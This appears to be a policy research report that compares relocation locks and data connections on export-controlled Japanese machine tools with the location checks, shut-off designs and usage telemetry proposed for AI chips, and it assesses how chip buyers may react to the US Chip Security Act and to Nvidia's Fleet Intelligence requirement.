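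The request doesn't include the parts the owner makes, the programs the machine runs or the hours it works. A visitor may see some of this anyway, because the workpieces are often beside the machine. Dealers' staff who follow JMTBA's advice will also ask about military work, which a motion sensor can't detect. A technician's visit can therefore reveal far more about the owner than the device that prompted it.

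The photographs Haas requests reveal less, because the owner takes them and can clear the table first. The same is true of the pictures JMTBA and CISTEC offered to METI in 2021.

### When the exporter and METI find out

The exporter finds out almost as soon as the maker does, because METI's 2010 notice requires the maker to ask for the exporter's agreement at once. Many makers export their own machines, in which case the information stays within one company.

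METI's notice doesn't require anyone to tell the ministry that a lock has tripped. METI hears about the move if the owner needs its consent or has broken a promise. If a firm under a new-style letter moves a lathe between its own factories in Thailand, the exporter would normally have nothing to report. If the firm sells the lathe to a company in another country without asking, it breaks the letter and the exporter has to report the breach. JMTBA also tells dealers to begin METI's consent procedure promptly when a customer bound by certain added commitments wants to resell or re-export a machine.

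The ministry learns little about the owner that it didn't already know. The export licence already named the user and usually the place. JMTBA (2024), in a notice on buyers' commitments, reminds buyers that METI "recognizes that you possess and use the machine tool", and that their promises last until they sell or scrap it. The lock only updates the record if the address has changed, so a buyer who objects to a foreign ministry having this information should object when signing the letter.

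### The connection that reports all day

Machine-tool makers also sell services that do send data back to them, such as remote diagnosis and monitoring of how heavily a factory uses its machines. DMG MORI's services are only partly optional, although people often describe such services as optional. In terms dated 5 May 2026 for machines installed in the European Union, DMG MORI (2026) states that each of its machines has a mobile connection that is already active and sends data to the company. The buyer consents by signing the supply contract and has to object to stop the data transfer.

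The data go to a cloud run by a DMG MORI subsidiary in Germany while the machine operates. The terms list dozens of signals, including:

- the serial number, operating hours, alarms and power consumption
- the number of parts made and the target quantity
- how long the current program has run and which tool is in use
- the names of the program and the workpiece
- log files from the machine and its control

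In the example values printed beside the signals, one program lasts 52 minutes and 36 seconds, and the counter stands at 35 workpieces out of a target of 50. If each run makes one part, an outsider could work out that the batch takes about 44 hours and that the machine will be free in about 13 hours. With a month of such data, they could estimate the factory's output and spare capacity, and perhaps its costs.

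The list doesn't include the program itself or a drawing of the part. The sample program name is only a job number and an operation number, which would mean little to a stranger, but a shop that names its files after its customers and their products would reveal both. The list doesn't include coordinates either, although the mobile operator must know roughly which mast the machine is using. So the lock gives DMG MORI only the machine's position, and this connection gives it the production data.

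The terms favour DMG MORI, which holds all rights in the data as between the two parties and pays nothing for them. It may use the data for maintenance, product development, advertising and sales offers, and to profile how the owner uses the machine. It may share non-personal data with its group companies and service providers, but needs the owner's written agreement to share that data with anyone else.

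Export control isn't among the agreement's stated purposes, so a ministry couldn't get the data under it just by asking, though a court or a new law might still compel DMG MORI to hand them over. The company can also amend the terms to meet legal requirements. It must give 30 days' notice, and an owner who doesn't object within 14 days of receiving the notice has accepted the change, so an owner who wants to keep production data from governments would have to read these notices.

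The owner can object to the whole agreement at any time, without giving a reason, and DMG MORI must then stop the data transmission within 14 days. The company may keep the data it already has unless he asks it to delete them. The EU's Data Act also gives him the right to download his data or have them sent to another firm, such as an independent repair company. These terms don't apply to a workshop in India or Vietnam, where export officials worry more about resale. Its rights would depend on its own contract and local law.

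### A scale of exposure

The kinds of exposure can be ranked by how much an outsider learns:

| What becomes known | What triggers it | How often data flow | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lock has tripped | A move or a hard shock | Once per event, when the owner asks for a code | The maker or its dealer, and the exporter; METI if the owner needs its consent or has broken a promise |
| Where the machine stands | Installation or a request for a code; with the Taiwanese software, a date three to six months after delivery | Once per check | The maker's staff, sometimes the dealer and the exporter; METI usually has the original address from the licence |
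| How much the machine works | Running a connected machine | While it operates | The maker, its group companies and service providers; the owner, through an online portal |
| What the machine makes | Running a connected machine (names of programs and workpieces) or a visit (the parts themselves) | While it operates, or once per visit | The same companies, or whoever visits |

Ordinary Japanese locks fall in the first two rows. A GPS tracker like those Ukraine's government recommends would also fall in the second row, but it would report continuously, as might a location check on an AI chip. The frequency matters because repeated readings do more than confirm an address. They are a kind of surveillance, even if a machine weighing several tonnes rarely moves.

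The most revealing data in the table go to the maker for commercial reasons. Buyers get something in return, such as a warning that a spindle is wearing out, and in the EU they can end the arrangement. This doesn't show that they would send the same data to a government, or to a maker acting for one.

### Control with little information

Once a lock has tripped, the maker can keep the machine idle by withholding the unlock code, even if it knows almost nothing about the customer's work. A company that receives production data all day, however, can't necessarily stop the machine. DMG MORI's data terms, for example, describe remote maintenance and software updates but no right to shut a machine down.

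*Machine Tools and Sanctions* (2025), a fact sheet from Switzerland's State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), advises exporters to put in place long-term means to verify a machine's location "or even restrict its operation", for example with activation codes. The word "even" suggests that the Swiss officials see restriction as the more serious step. The fact sheet also advises exporters to get the customer's agreement to measures such as regular access and location checks before the sale, so that the buyer at least knows about them.

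The ordinary lock gives the maker less power than a remote shut-off would, because the maker gains leverage only when the machine is moved or takes a hard knock. An owner who leaves the machine in place can dispute an unpaid bill with the maker and keep working, but one who has to move because his lease has run out is in a much weaker position. The Taiwanese software locks according to the date instead, so every owner has to satisfy the manufacturer at least once.

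METI wrote its rules to stop makers from giving out codes too easily. The rules don't require the maker or the exporter to unlock a machine once the owner shows that the move was legitimate, and they set no deadline and provide no appeal. An honest owner therefore depends on his contract, on ordinary commercial law and on the maker's wish to sell him another machine. That last protection is probably strong for a car-parts group that buys every year and weak for a small shop that bought one used lathe.

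The maker also has some leverage over customers whose machines have never locked. In its notice on commitments, JMTBA warns that a customer who breaks an assurance about one machine may lose service for others that it has used as promised. The Thai customer with 48 controlled items could therefore put the upkeep of 47 at risk by carelessly selling one. This threat requires no device, and it may worry the owner of a large factory more than the lock does.

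DMG MORI lost orders because customers refused its relocation device. The device would have told the maker very little, so if those customers were honest, they were probably objecting to the maker's control or to the inconvenience. Customers can't get the machine without the lock, though European owners can end the data connection with an email.

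## What location and shut-off features are proposed for AI chips, and how have sellers and buyers reacted?

The proposals for AI chips cover location checks, shut-off features (some of which would only slow the chip down) and usage telemetry, meaning reports on things like how busy the chip is and how much power it draws. They are easier to follow if telemetry is treated separately, just as DMG MORI keeps its relocation lock separate from the connection that sends it production data. The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, calls for location checks or something similar. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, now requires some customers to run software that combines a location check with telemetry.

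### Timing a chip's reply

GPS is a poor way to check on an owner who may be lying. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, puts the cost of faking GPS signals at about $200. GPS may also work as poorly inside a data centre as inside a factory. IAPS prefers a delay-based check, which relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

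1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks, using a matching public key, that the reply came from that chip.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

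The signal has to go there and back, so the formula is:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in a vacuum travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious inspector would use 1,500 km, because a radio link through the air is faster than fibre. IAPS also warns that a system estimating distance from typical internet speeds can place a chip closer than it is if the chip has a private fibre line without the usual congestion. The speed-of-light limit doesn't have this weakness.

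Suppose a US licence allows a chip to go to Johor, Malaysia, and the landmark is in neighbouring Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip isn't in mainland China, since even Hainan, the southernmost province, is almost 2,000 km away. If a smuggler moves the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, its reply will take at least 17 milliseconds, or 26 through fibre. Leaving a computer in Johor to answer the landmark wouldn't hide the delay, because that computer would have to forward the number to Shenzhen for the chip to sign.

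The check therefore depends on the key staying inside the chip. Anyone who extracted it could copy it to the computer in Johor, which would then answer on time while the chip ran in Shenzhen.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a congested network or an indirect cable route can easily add 20 milliseconds, which the landmark can't distinguish from a move. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, and using several landmarks can narrow down the area. IAPS estimates the accuracy at between 10 km and 1,000 km, which is enough to tell most countries apart but not to place a chip in a particular building. The method works badly near borders. For example, Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out China, including the time the chip takes to sign it.

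The landmark needs only the chip's identity, its signature and the time, not the customer's AI models or data, or any measure of how hard the chip is working. It does learn that the chip is switched on and connected, and it normally sees a network address. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rated delay-based checks as highly effective and "not invasive". They rated on-site inspections as equally effective but invasive. These ratings are judgements rather than results, because nobody was yet using delay-based checks to enforce export controls.

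There is also a strong case against relying on inspection visits alone. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men set up dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers for inspectors to find, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant. The dummy servers would have failed a delay-based check because they can't sign a random number.

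A chip can't respond to the location check while it is on a ship or in a warehouse, whereas a machine tool's relocation detector can register a move while the machine is unplugged. A chip that its owner never connects to the internet won't respond either, so a regulator has to decide how to interpret a missing response. The chip may be in China, but it may also have broken down or be running on a private network.

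### Locking and metering

IAPS treats shutting a chip off as a separate step that a regulator could add later. Under "region locking", a chip would stop working if nobody could verify its location. A milder version would only slow the chip's links to other chips. Thousands of chips must exchange data constantly to train a large AI model, so slower links would badly hamper a training cluster while leaving a single chip useful for smaller jobs.

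A region lock would make mistakes more expensive. If network congestion delays a chip's reply to an ordinary location check, the owner may get an email asking for an explanation, but with a region lock the same delay could interrupt work that customers are paying for.

Some researchers want to build the controls into the silicon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms, including Petrie's design for thousands of small off-switches spread across a chip. Each switch holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and blocks essential circuits unless it has a valid licence. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100.

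Another design, called FlexHEG, puts a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors every instruction and all the data going to and from the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed switches, but an attacker who breaks into it defeats the whole system. Ansari found no published estimate of how much the design would slow the chip.

Both designs would give the licence issuer much more power than a relocation detector gives a machine builder. An owner who never moved the chip would still need new permission to keep using it, much as with the Taiwanese software lock.

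These designs are years away. Ansari rated metering built into chips as still needing research and development. Ansari also cited an estimate that this work would take 18 months to 4 years, and that wide enough deployment would take another 4 years. If a chip company had started in April 2026, the feature would be widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034.

Usage telemetry is much closer to ready, since chips already measure most of what it would report. The H100 has counters for its calculations, memory accesses, link traffic and power. Ansari also reported that software had identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power consumption, network traffic and how busy the chips were. The data centre operators cooperated in that case, and nobody has systematically tested the method on a customer who disguises the work. Someone reading these signals could probably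 tell when a company was training a model, for how long and on how many chips, but wouldn't see the model itself.

| Feature | Examples | What an outsider learns | What an outsider can do to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Delay-based checks | The chip's rough position, and that it is online | Nothing directly |
| Shut-off feature | Region locking; Petrie's off-switches; FlexHEG | Depends on the design; perhaps only that a licence is due | Stop it or slow it |
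| Usage telemetry | Reports on load, power and errors | How much the chip works, and perhaps on what kind of task | Nothing directly |

### From boot locks to location checks

The Chip Security Act began as a proposal by Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips. He wanted regulators to track chips and stop them from starting up without a proper export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The bill left out the start-up lock. Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025 with Foster as co-lead, and Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

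The original text of the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a mechanism to verify their location, according to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Exporters would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with the mechanism. The department would also study whether to add mechanisms that check a chip's workload, degrade its performance or shut it off. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives a milder reading, in which the draft avoids mandatory kill switches and leaves throttling and telemetry for a later review. The two accounts are compatible, since a study would not require anyone to add these features but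 would keep them under consideration.

In August 2025 the House Rules Committee (2025) received the Act's text as an amendment to that year's defence bill. The amendment proposed giving Commerce two years to assess what "enhancements", if any, the chips needed. The Act did not become law in 2025.

By the following spring the sponsors had added a rule of construction, according to the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety campaign group that supports the bill. The rule bars officials and courts from interpreting the Act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (a feature that stops a device from working outside a permitted area). Commerce therefore can't use the Act to demand a start-up lock, but a chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law.

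The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters needed confidence that the chips wouldn't reach the Chinese military.

An amendment dated 28 June 2026 and published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would give Commerce a year to write the final rule. The rule "may include" a requirement to tell BIS whenever a chip's mechanism fails to confirm what it should. This could matter a great deal to owners, because slow networks will make some chips fail a delay-based check even when they are where they should be, and Commerce would decide whether each failure must be reported to the US government. The amendment also calls for flexibility in countries where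 privacy or data-localisation laws (which keep certain data in the country) make the usual approach difficult. The drafters evidently expected some buyers' governments to object to chips that report abroad.

### Three ways to comply

Under the Act, a company could rely on facility inspections, its own attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), covering the same report, adds that signals are the hardest option to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, concluded in September that they were also the cheapest. IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only system would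 cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

A buyer who disliked the signals might therefore be able to ask for inspections instead, though an inspector walking round a data centre would learn far more about it than the signals reveal. Attestations would be the least intrusive option, but they depend on the signing company's honesty.

Whichever option a company chooses, the Act provides only for locating the chip. Infobae points out that it wouldn't let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong country, so the authorities would still have to investigate the people who moved it.

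Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports that the bill also mentions a benefit for buyers, since better detection of smuggling is expected to allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. This is an expectation rather than a licence rule like the one METI wrote for machine tools with detectors.

### Supporters and opponents

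The bill has sponsors from both parties and support from conservative security groups and campaigners on AI risk. Dorsey (2026) argued for it at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. A group of companies that track shipments of sensitive technology also argued for it, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026). These companies know the subject, but some might also hope to sell the tracking.

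The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wanted the technology validated at global scale first. The CAIS Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system globally without deploying it. It also pointed to working prototypes on the H100. The prototypes suggest that the idea is feasible, but they don't show how often chips in permitted locations would fail the check on ordinary networks around the world. Commerce could measure this by starting with a few countries.

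The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries that a mandatory mechanism would give hackers a new way to break in. A shut-off feature is the most dangerous, since an attacker who controlled it could stop a whole data centre. A chip that only signs random numbers gives an attacker much less to exploit, although any new code can contain mistakes.

Shao (2026), in a New York University law journal, supports the bill's aim but criticises its ambiguous language and lack of enforcement mechanisms, and fears that it could harm the US chip industry without stopping smugglers. FDD Action's (2026) list of the bill's provisions from 3 March included authority for BIS to enforce the security requirements, so the sponsors may have dealt with part of this criticism.

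### Into the defence bill

By November 2026 the Senate had included the Act and two other chip export measures in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House had discussed the measures with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed them.

Support grew after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed over alleged smuggling to China, and the company says it complies with export law.

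Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to include the three measures in the final package. Eastland reported this for Bloomberg in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, who said the bills had changed little. She described the Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), from the same day, the head of an advocacy group gave up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. With Scott's approval, the odds were probably higher.

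Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027 to require licences for operating advanced processors, with each chip verifying its licence before it connects. The bill would bring back the start-up lock that the Act left out, so buyers might reasonably consider it when deciding how to react to location checks.

### How Nvidia changed its position

Nvidia used to say that it "cannot track products after they are sold", but according to HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*, the remark was about second-hand Jetson products rather than data-centre chips.

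In 2025 the Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*, the company's security chief, David Reber Jr., responded with a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware". He argued that any secret backdoor is a dangerous vulnerability, but his argument did not rule out software that a customer knowingly installs.

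In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, and it would work first on Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips at the time, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, which carried the Reuters story. Nvidia publicly described the software as a tool for monitoring the health and inventory of a customer's chips. It also said that its chips had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. The new software was consistent with that statement because it runs on the customer's server.

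Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, which is free. Nvidia says the program only reads data and can't change the server's settings, and has published the source code so customers can check. The program reports power, temperature, errors and how busy the chips are to Nvidia's cloud service. It also collects evidence, signed with certificates stored on the chip, that nobody has altered the chip's configuration. Nvidia offers this signed check only for Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, so the tool has weaker proof of identity for the older H100 and H200.

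Fleet Intelligence therefore collects much more than a location check needs. The software in Ansari's survey detected AI training from signals including power and load. Nvidia, or anyone else with the same data, could probably work out when a customer was training a model.

For most of 2026 Nvidia didn't present the tool as a way to catch smugglers. In early October it told MIT Technology Review that authorities and reporters had found only negligible diversion of controlled products. On 1 October US authorities had arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with papers for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

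Foster then said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" about the tracking in the Act. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. His account is plausible because the company had been promoting the idea of a similar tool for a year. The CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

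On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. That is a modest share of Nvidia's output, since its own cloud service alone runs hundreds of thousands of its chips.

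According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, the required tool is meant to let operators prove the location of their chips to BIS auditors, and is neither a GPS unit in the chip nor a remote shut-off. A customer can presumably delete the program and keep running the chips. Nvidia would see the reports stop and could then visit the customer or refuse to sell it more chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties.

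### Beijing's objection

A US bill that had not passed made Chinese authorities suspicious of AI chips already on sale, before those chips had any location check. TRT World links the authorities' questions about the chips to the US push for geolocation tools, which the regulator feared could act as backdoors into secure systems. Nvidia denied this.

China may also be using its public inquiry into Nvidia to get its companies to buy Chinese chips, which the inquiry encourages whether or not officials believe in the backdoor. In December 2025 President Trump allowed exports of the H200 to China, but analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it. By August 2026 Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres were near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. US restrictions, Chinese industrial policy and fear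 of backdoors could each explain part of the low sales.

Chinese companies seem less worried than their government. Some rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, where the operator can cut them off at any time and measure how much computing they use. This gives a foreign company more control and information than a location check would. They may accept these terms only because they can't buy the best chips.

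### Cloud companies and dealers

Buyers outside China have said little in public. Nvidia developed Fleet Intelligence with early customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. In Nvidia's announcement, Lambda's chief scientific officer praised the tool for catching failures and early warning signs, but he didn't mention location. Lambda had chosen to use the tool, and his comment shows that a customer can want the telemetry to monitor its own hardware.

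International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with an Asian hub in Malaysia, sells Nvidia equipment. Its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that the company would adopt the software if promising to do so helped its customers get approved for chips. He complained mainly about a mid-November Commerce Department rule that requires licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. He said customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

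Rudometkin is a seller, and he spoke on the day of Nvidia's announcement, before any customer had experience with the requirement. Still, he objected to delay and to treating honest customers as suspects, not to the chips reporting their location. Commerce doesn't appear to have promised easier licences to buyers who run the software, so they may face both monitoring and delay.

Other buyers in the region may have little choice about being monitored. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. World Journal, citing CNBC, reported that Nvidia was also asking cloud customers to promise not to install its chips in restricted locations or let restricted companies use them remotely. The promise about remote use goes further than METI's assurance letters,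 which concern the machine and its owner, because it makes a cloud company responsible for its remote customers too.

Companies and governments in the Gulf, which have ordered large numbers of US chips, don't appear to have said publicly whether they would accept location checks. Nobody appears to have published a survey of chip buyers about them either. DMG MORI disclosed how much business it lost to customers who refused its lock, but Nvidia, whose requirement was only days old by early December, hasn't published a comparable figure.

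## How well does the machine-tool experience predict what AI chip buyers will accept?

The argument from machine tools to AI chips has four steps:

1. Customers kept buying Japanese machine tools after builders put a lock in them.
2. They had particular reasons for putting up with the lock.
3. Buyers of AI chips have the same reasons.
4. So buyers of AI chips would put up with similar features.

Nobody appears to have published this argument in detail, so the comparison below is an inference from two separate records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists precedents for tracking the location of AI chips, including international monitoring of nuclear material and a US law on tracing prescription drugs, but doesn't mention machine tools.

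Chris Miller, who studies the chip industry at Tufts University, expected governments to require GPS-like tracking on chipmaking machines, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Regulators Could Mandate Location Tracking for Certain Chip Exports, Expert Says*. He thought companies would be open to this because they already want to know who their customers resell to. But he also said that makers have little incentive to follow a machine through several sales, since they often face no direct liability. Both remarks concern sellers, and a buyer who plans to resell gains nothing from letting the maker track the machine.

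### Why customers kept buying

Citizen and Mazak have installed the lock on every new machine since about 2007 and are still in business, though some of their customers may not have known about the lock.

The best evidence about customers who knew about the locking device comes from DMG MORI, which lost about ¥8 billion of orders in its 2023 financial year by refusing to sell machines without it. The company takes roughly ¥500 billion of orders a year, so about 98 percent of orders by value went ahead. This estimate relies on the company's own count of its losses and leaves out customers who heard about the device and never asked for a quotation.

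Nobody seems to have surveyed those customers about why they agreed, but the most likely reason is that the lock doesn't interfere with ordinary work. If a shop moves a ¥50 million machining centre once in ten years, waits one working day for the code and loses ¥100,000 of output, the lock costs it 0.2 percent of the machine's price. A month's wait, like the one an owner complained about in 2014, would cost about ¥2 million, or 4 percent.

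The lock also made owners only slightly more dependent on the manufacturer than they already were. A technician usually installs a precision machine and recalibrates it after a move, so the owner can request the unlock code during a service call they would have made anyway. Customers who wanted to avoid the lock often found that competing machines had one too or weren't as good.

Some buyers probably bought these machine tools because they didn't know about the locks. That can't help predict what chip buyers will do, because anyone spending tens of millions of dollars on Nvidia chips at the end of 2026 will probably have read about location checks before signing.

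### Do chip buyers have the same reasons?

| | Japanese machine tools with the lock | AI chips | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and weight | Often several tonnes; owners rarely move them | A few kilograms at most on a circuit board | Weakens it: chips are easy to move, so checks have to recur |
| Units sold | Probably tens of thousands a year | Millions a year | Weakens it for any check that needs a person |
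| Installation by the maker's staff | Usual | Unusual; the server supplier or the owner's staff do it | Weakens it: there is no routine visit to combine with the check |
| Dependence on service | Parts, repairs and recalibration for decades | Software updates for some years, and access to the next generation of chips | Roughly neutral |
| Rivals without the feature | Chinese builders and some others, often less precise | Huawei and other Chinese makers, with limited output | Strengthens it for now, outside China |
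| Who holds the release | The maker, with the exporter's agreement | Nobody for a location check; undecided for a lock | Strengthens it for location checks and weakens it for locks |
| Secrecy of the work done | Customers' parts and programs; the lock records neither | AI models, customers' data and the timing of training; telemetry can reveal the timing | Depends on the feature |
| Government behind the rule | Japan | United States | Weakens it, above all in China |

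The difference in numbers affects how a check can work. *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman's sceptical essay about tracking and disabling chips, cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024. By comparison, Japanese machine-tool builders counted 10,844 cases under old assurance letters in 2014. A person can answer a call about each lathe, but not about each chip. However, if a network fault makes all 10,000 chips in one data centre fail a check on the same morning, one explanation should be enough.

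Chip buyers also have fewer alternatives than lathe buyers. Kellerman puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chip design at 70 to 95 percent. The Chip Security Act would apply to comparable chips from other American companies too, so a buyer couldn't avoid the check by switching to one of them.

Chinese chips are scarce and expensive to make. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, report in *The Lithography Loophole* that Huawei shipped about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, mostly from stockpiled silicon that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produced before US sanctions. China's newest production process costs an estimated 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, and as few as 20 percent of the chips it produces may work.

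A buyer with no other supplier will probably accept the seller's conditions. As with the most precise machine tools, the purchase is then weak evidence that the buyer has little objection to the conditions.

### Location checks

A location check on an AI chip demands less of the buyer than a machine tool's relocation detector. According to the CAIS Action Fund, a chip running location software would keep working even after it was moved. The check is also much less precise. A DMG MORI employee confirms which building a machine tool is in, whereas a delay-based check places a chip only within an area tens or hundreds of kilometres across. Buyers who accept relocation detectors should therefore find location checks easier to accept.

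But chip owners would be checked more often than machine-tool owners. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal to link export rules to security features, includes a draft rule that suggests monthly checks. That makes 60 readings over five years, against one or two for a typical lathe. If the chip stays where it is, an official learns little more from 60 readings than from one, except for when the chip was offline.

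The US government would also hold the results, or could ask for them. Kellerman quotes a clause in the 2025 bill that would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Machine-tool buyers have accepted something similar from METI, which usually has their address from the export licence.

Burga named India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand as possible hotspots for diverting AI chips, and METI's 2014 condition on dealers' stock covered all six. Companies there have been able to buy controlled machine tools from stock only with a lock, and they still buy them. They are therefore the most relevant sample for predicting what chip buyers will accept, although the chip buyers are cloud companies and the lathe buyers are mostly manufacturers.

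Buyers' willingness to accept monitoring should depend heavily on what they get in return. Suppose a cloud company in Johor orders 1,000 chips and expects to rent out each one for $2 an hour. If location checks shortened its wait for a licence by 90 days, it could earn up to $4.32 million more (1,000 × $2 × 24 hours × 90 days). Burga's figures imply a price of about $25,000 a chip, so the extra revenue would equal about 17 percent of the order's price. If the checks didn't shorten the wait, the company would be monitored without earning this extra revenue.

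The machine-tool experience is therefore a fairly good guide to what buyers outside China will accept, provided that honest owners can clear up a failed check quickly. It doesn't work for China, where the authorities questioned Nvidia about backdoors even in a chip that had no location check. Few advanced chips are still sold there legally, so there is little chance to test the prediction. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China, according to Eastland, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026.

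### Shut-off features

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the closest to a relocation detector. An AI chip would use signal delays to detect that it had crossed an unauthorised border, then disable its key functions. They think chipmakers could add this by updating the firmware (the code closest to the hardware) without redesigning the chip.

This is less restrictive than the Japanese lock in one way, because METI's standard requires a machine to lock if it moves to another floor, whereas the chip's owner could take it anywhere in a permitted country. But a machine tool that nobody moves can run indefinitely without contacting anyone, while the chip needs outside signals to detect a move, so its designer has to decide what it does when they stop. If the chip keeps running, a smuggler can defeat the check just by keeping it offline. If it shuts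 down, an honest owner depends on the network, the landmark servers and whoever operates them.

Machine tools usually lock one at a time, though an earthquake might lock many, whereas a fault in a chip-licensing server could stop every chip in a data centre at once. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each earning $2 an hour, would lose $480,000 for each day it was stopped. An owner might accept that risk if such faults were very rare, but nobody has run a licensing system like this at scale and measured how often they occur.

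Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many governments won't accept one state having this much leverage over them. Researchers have suggested requiring several independent jurisdictions to agree before anyone disables a chip, but nobody has worked out the details. METI's rule that the maker and the exporter must both approve an unlock code is a simple version of shared control. But both companies are normally Japanese and answer to the same ministry, so the rule would do little to reassure a government worried about Japan.

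A buyer can worry about dependence even when the seller has no remote off switch. Kellerman recalls rumours in Europe that the United States could remotely disable the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. There is no such switch, but the aircraft need American maintenance and software updates, which Washington could withhold. A machine tool that locks when moved creates a similar but much smaller dependence, which some of DMG MORI's customers still refused.

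At most, the machine-tool record suggests that buyers might accept a lock that trips only when they move the chip, that a known company releases within a day or so, and that otherwise needs no outside contact. Region locking, however, depends on outside signals, and the expiring licences in Petrie's design would require owners to seek permission even if they never moved their chips. The Taiwanese lock, which has a date-based check, is a better comparison for those designs, but nobody has published how buyers reacted to it.

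### Usage telemetry

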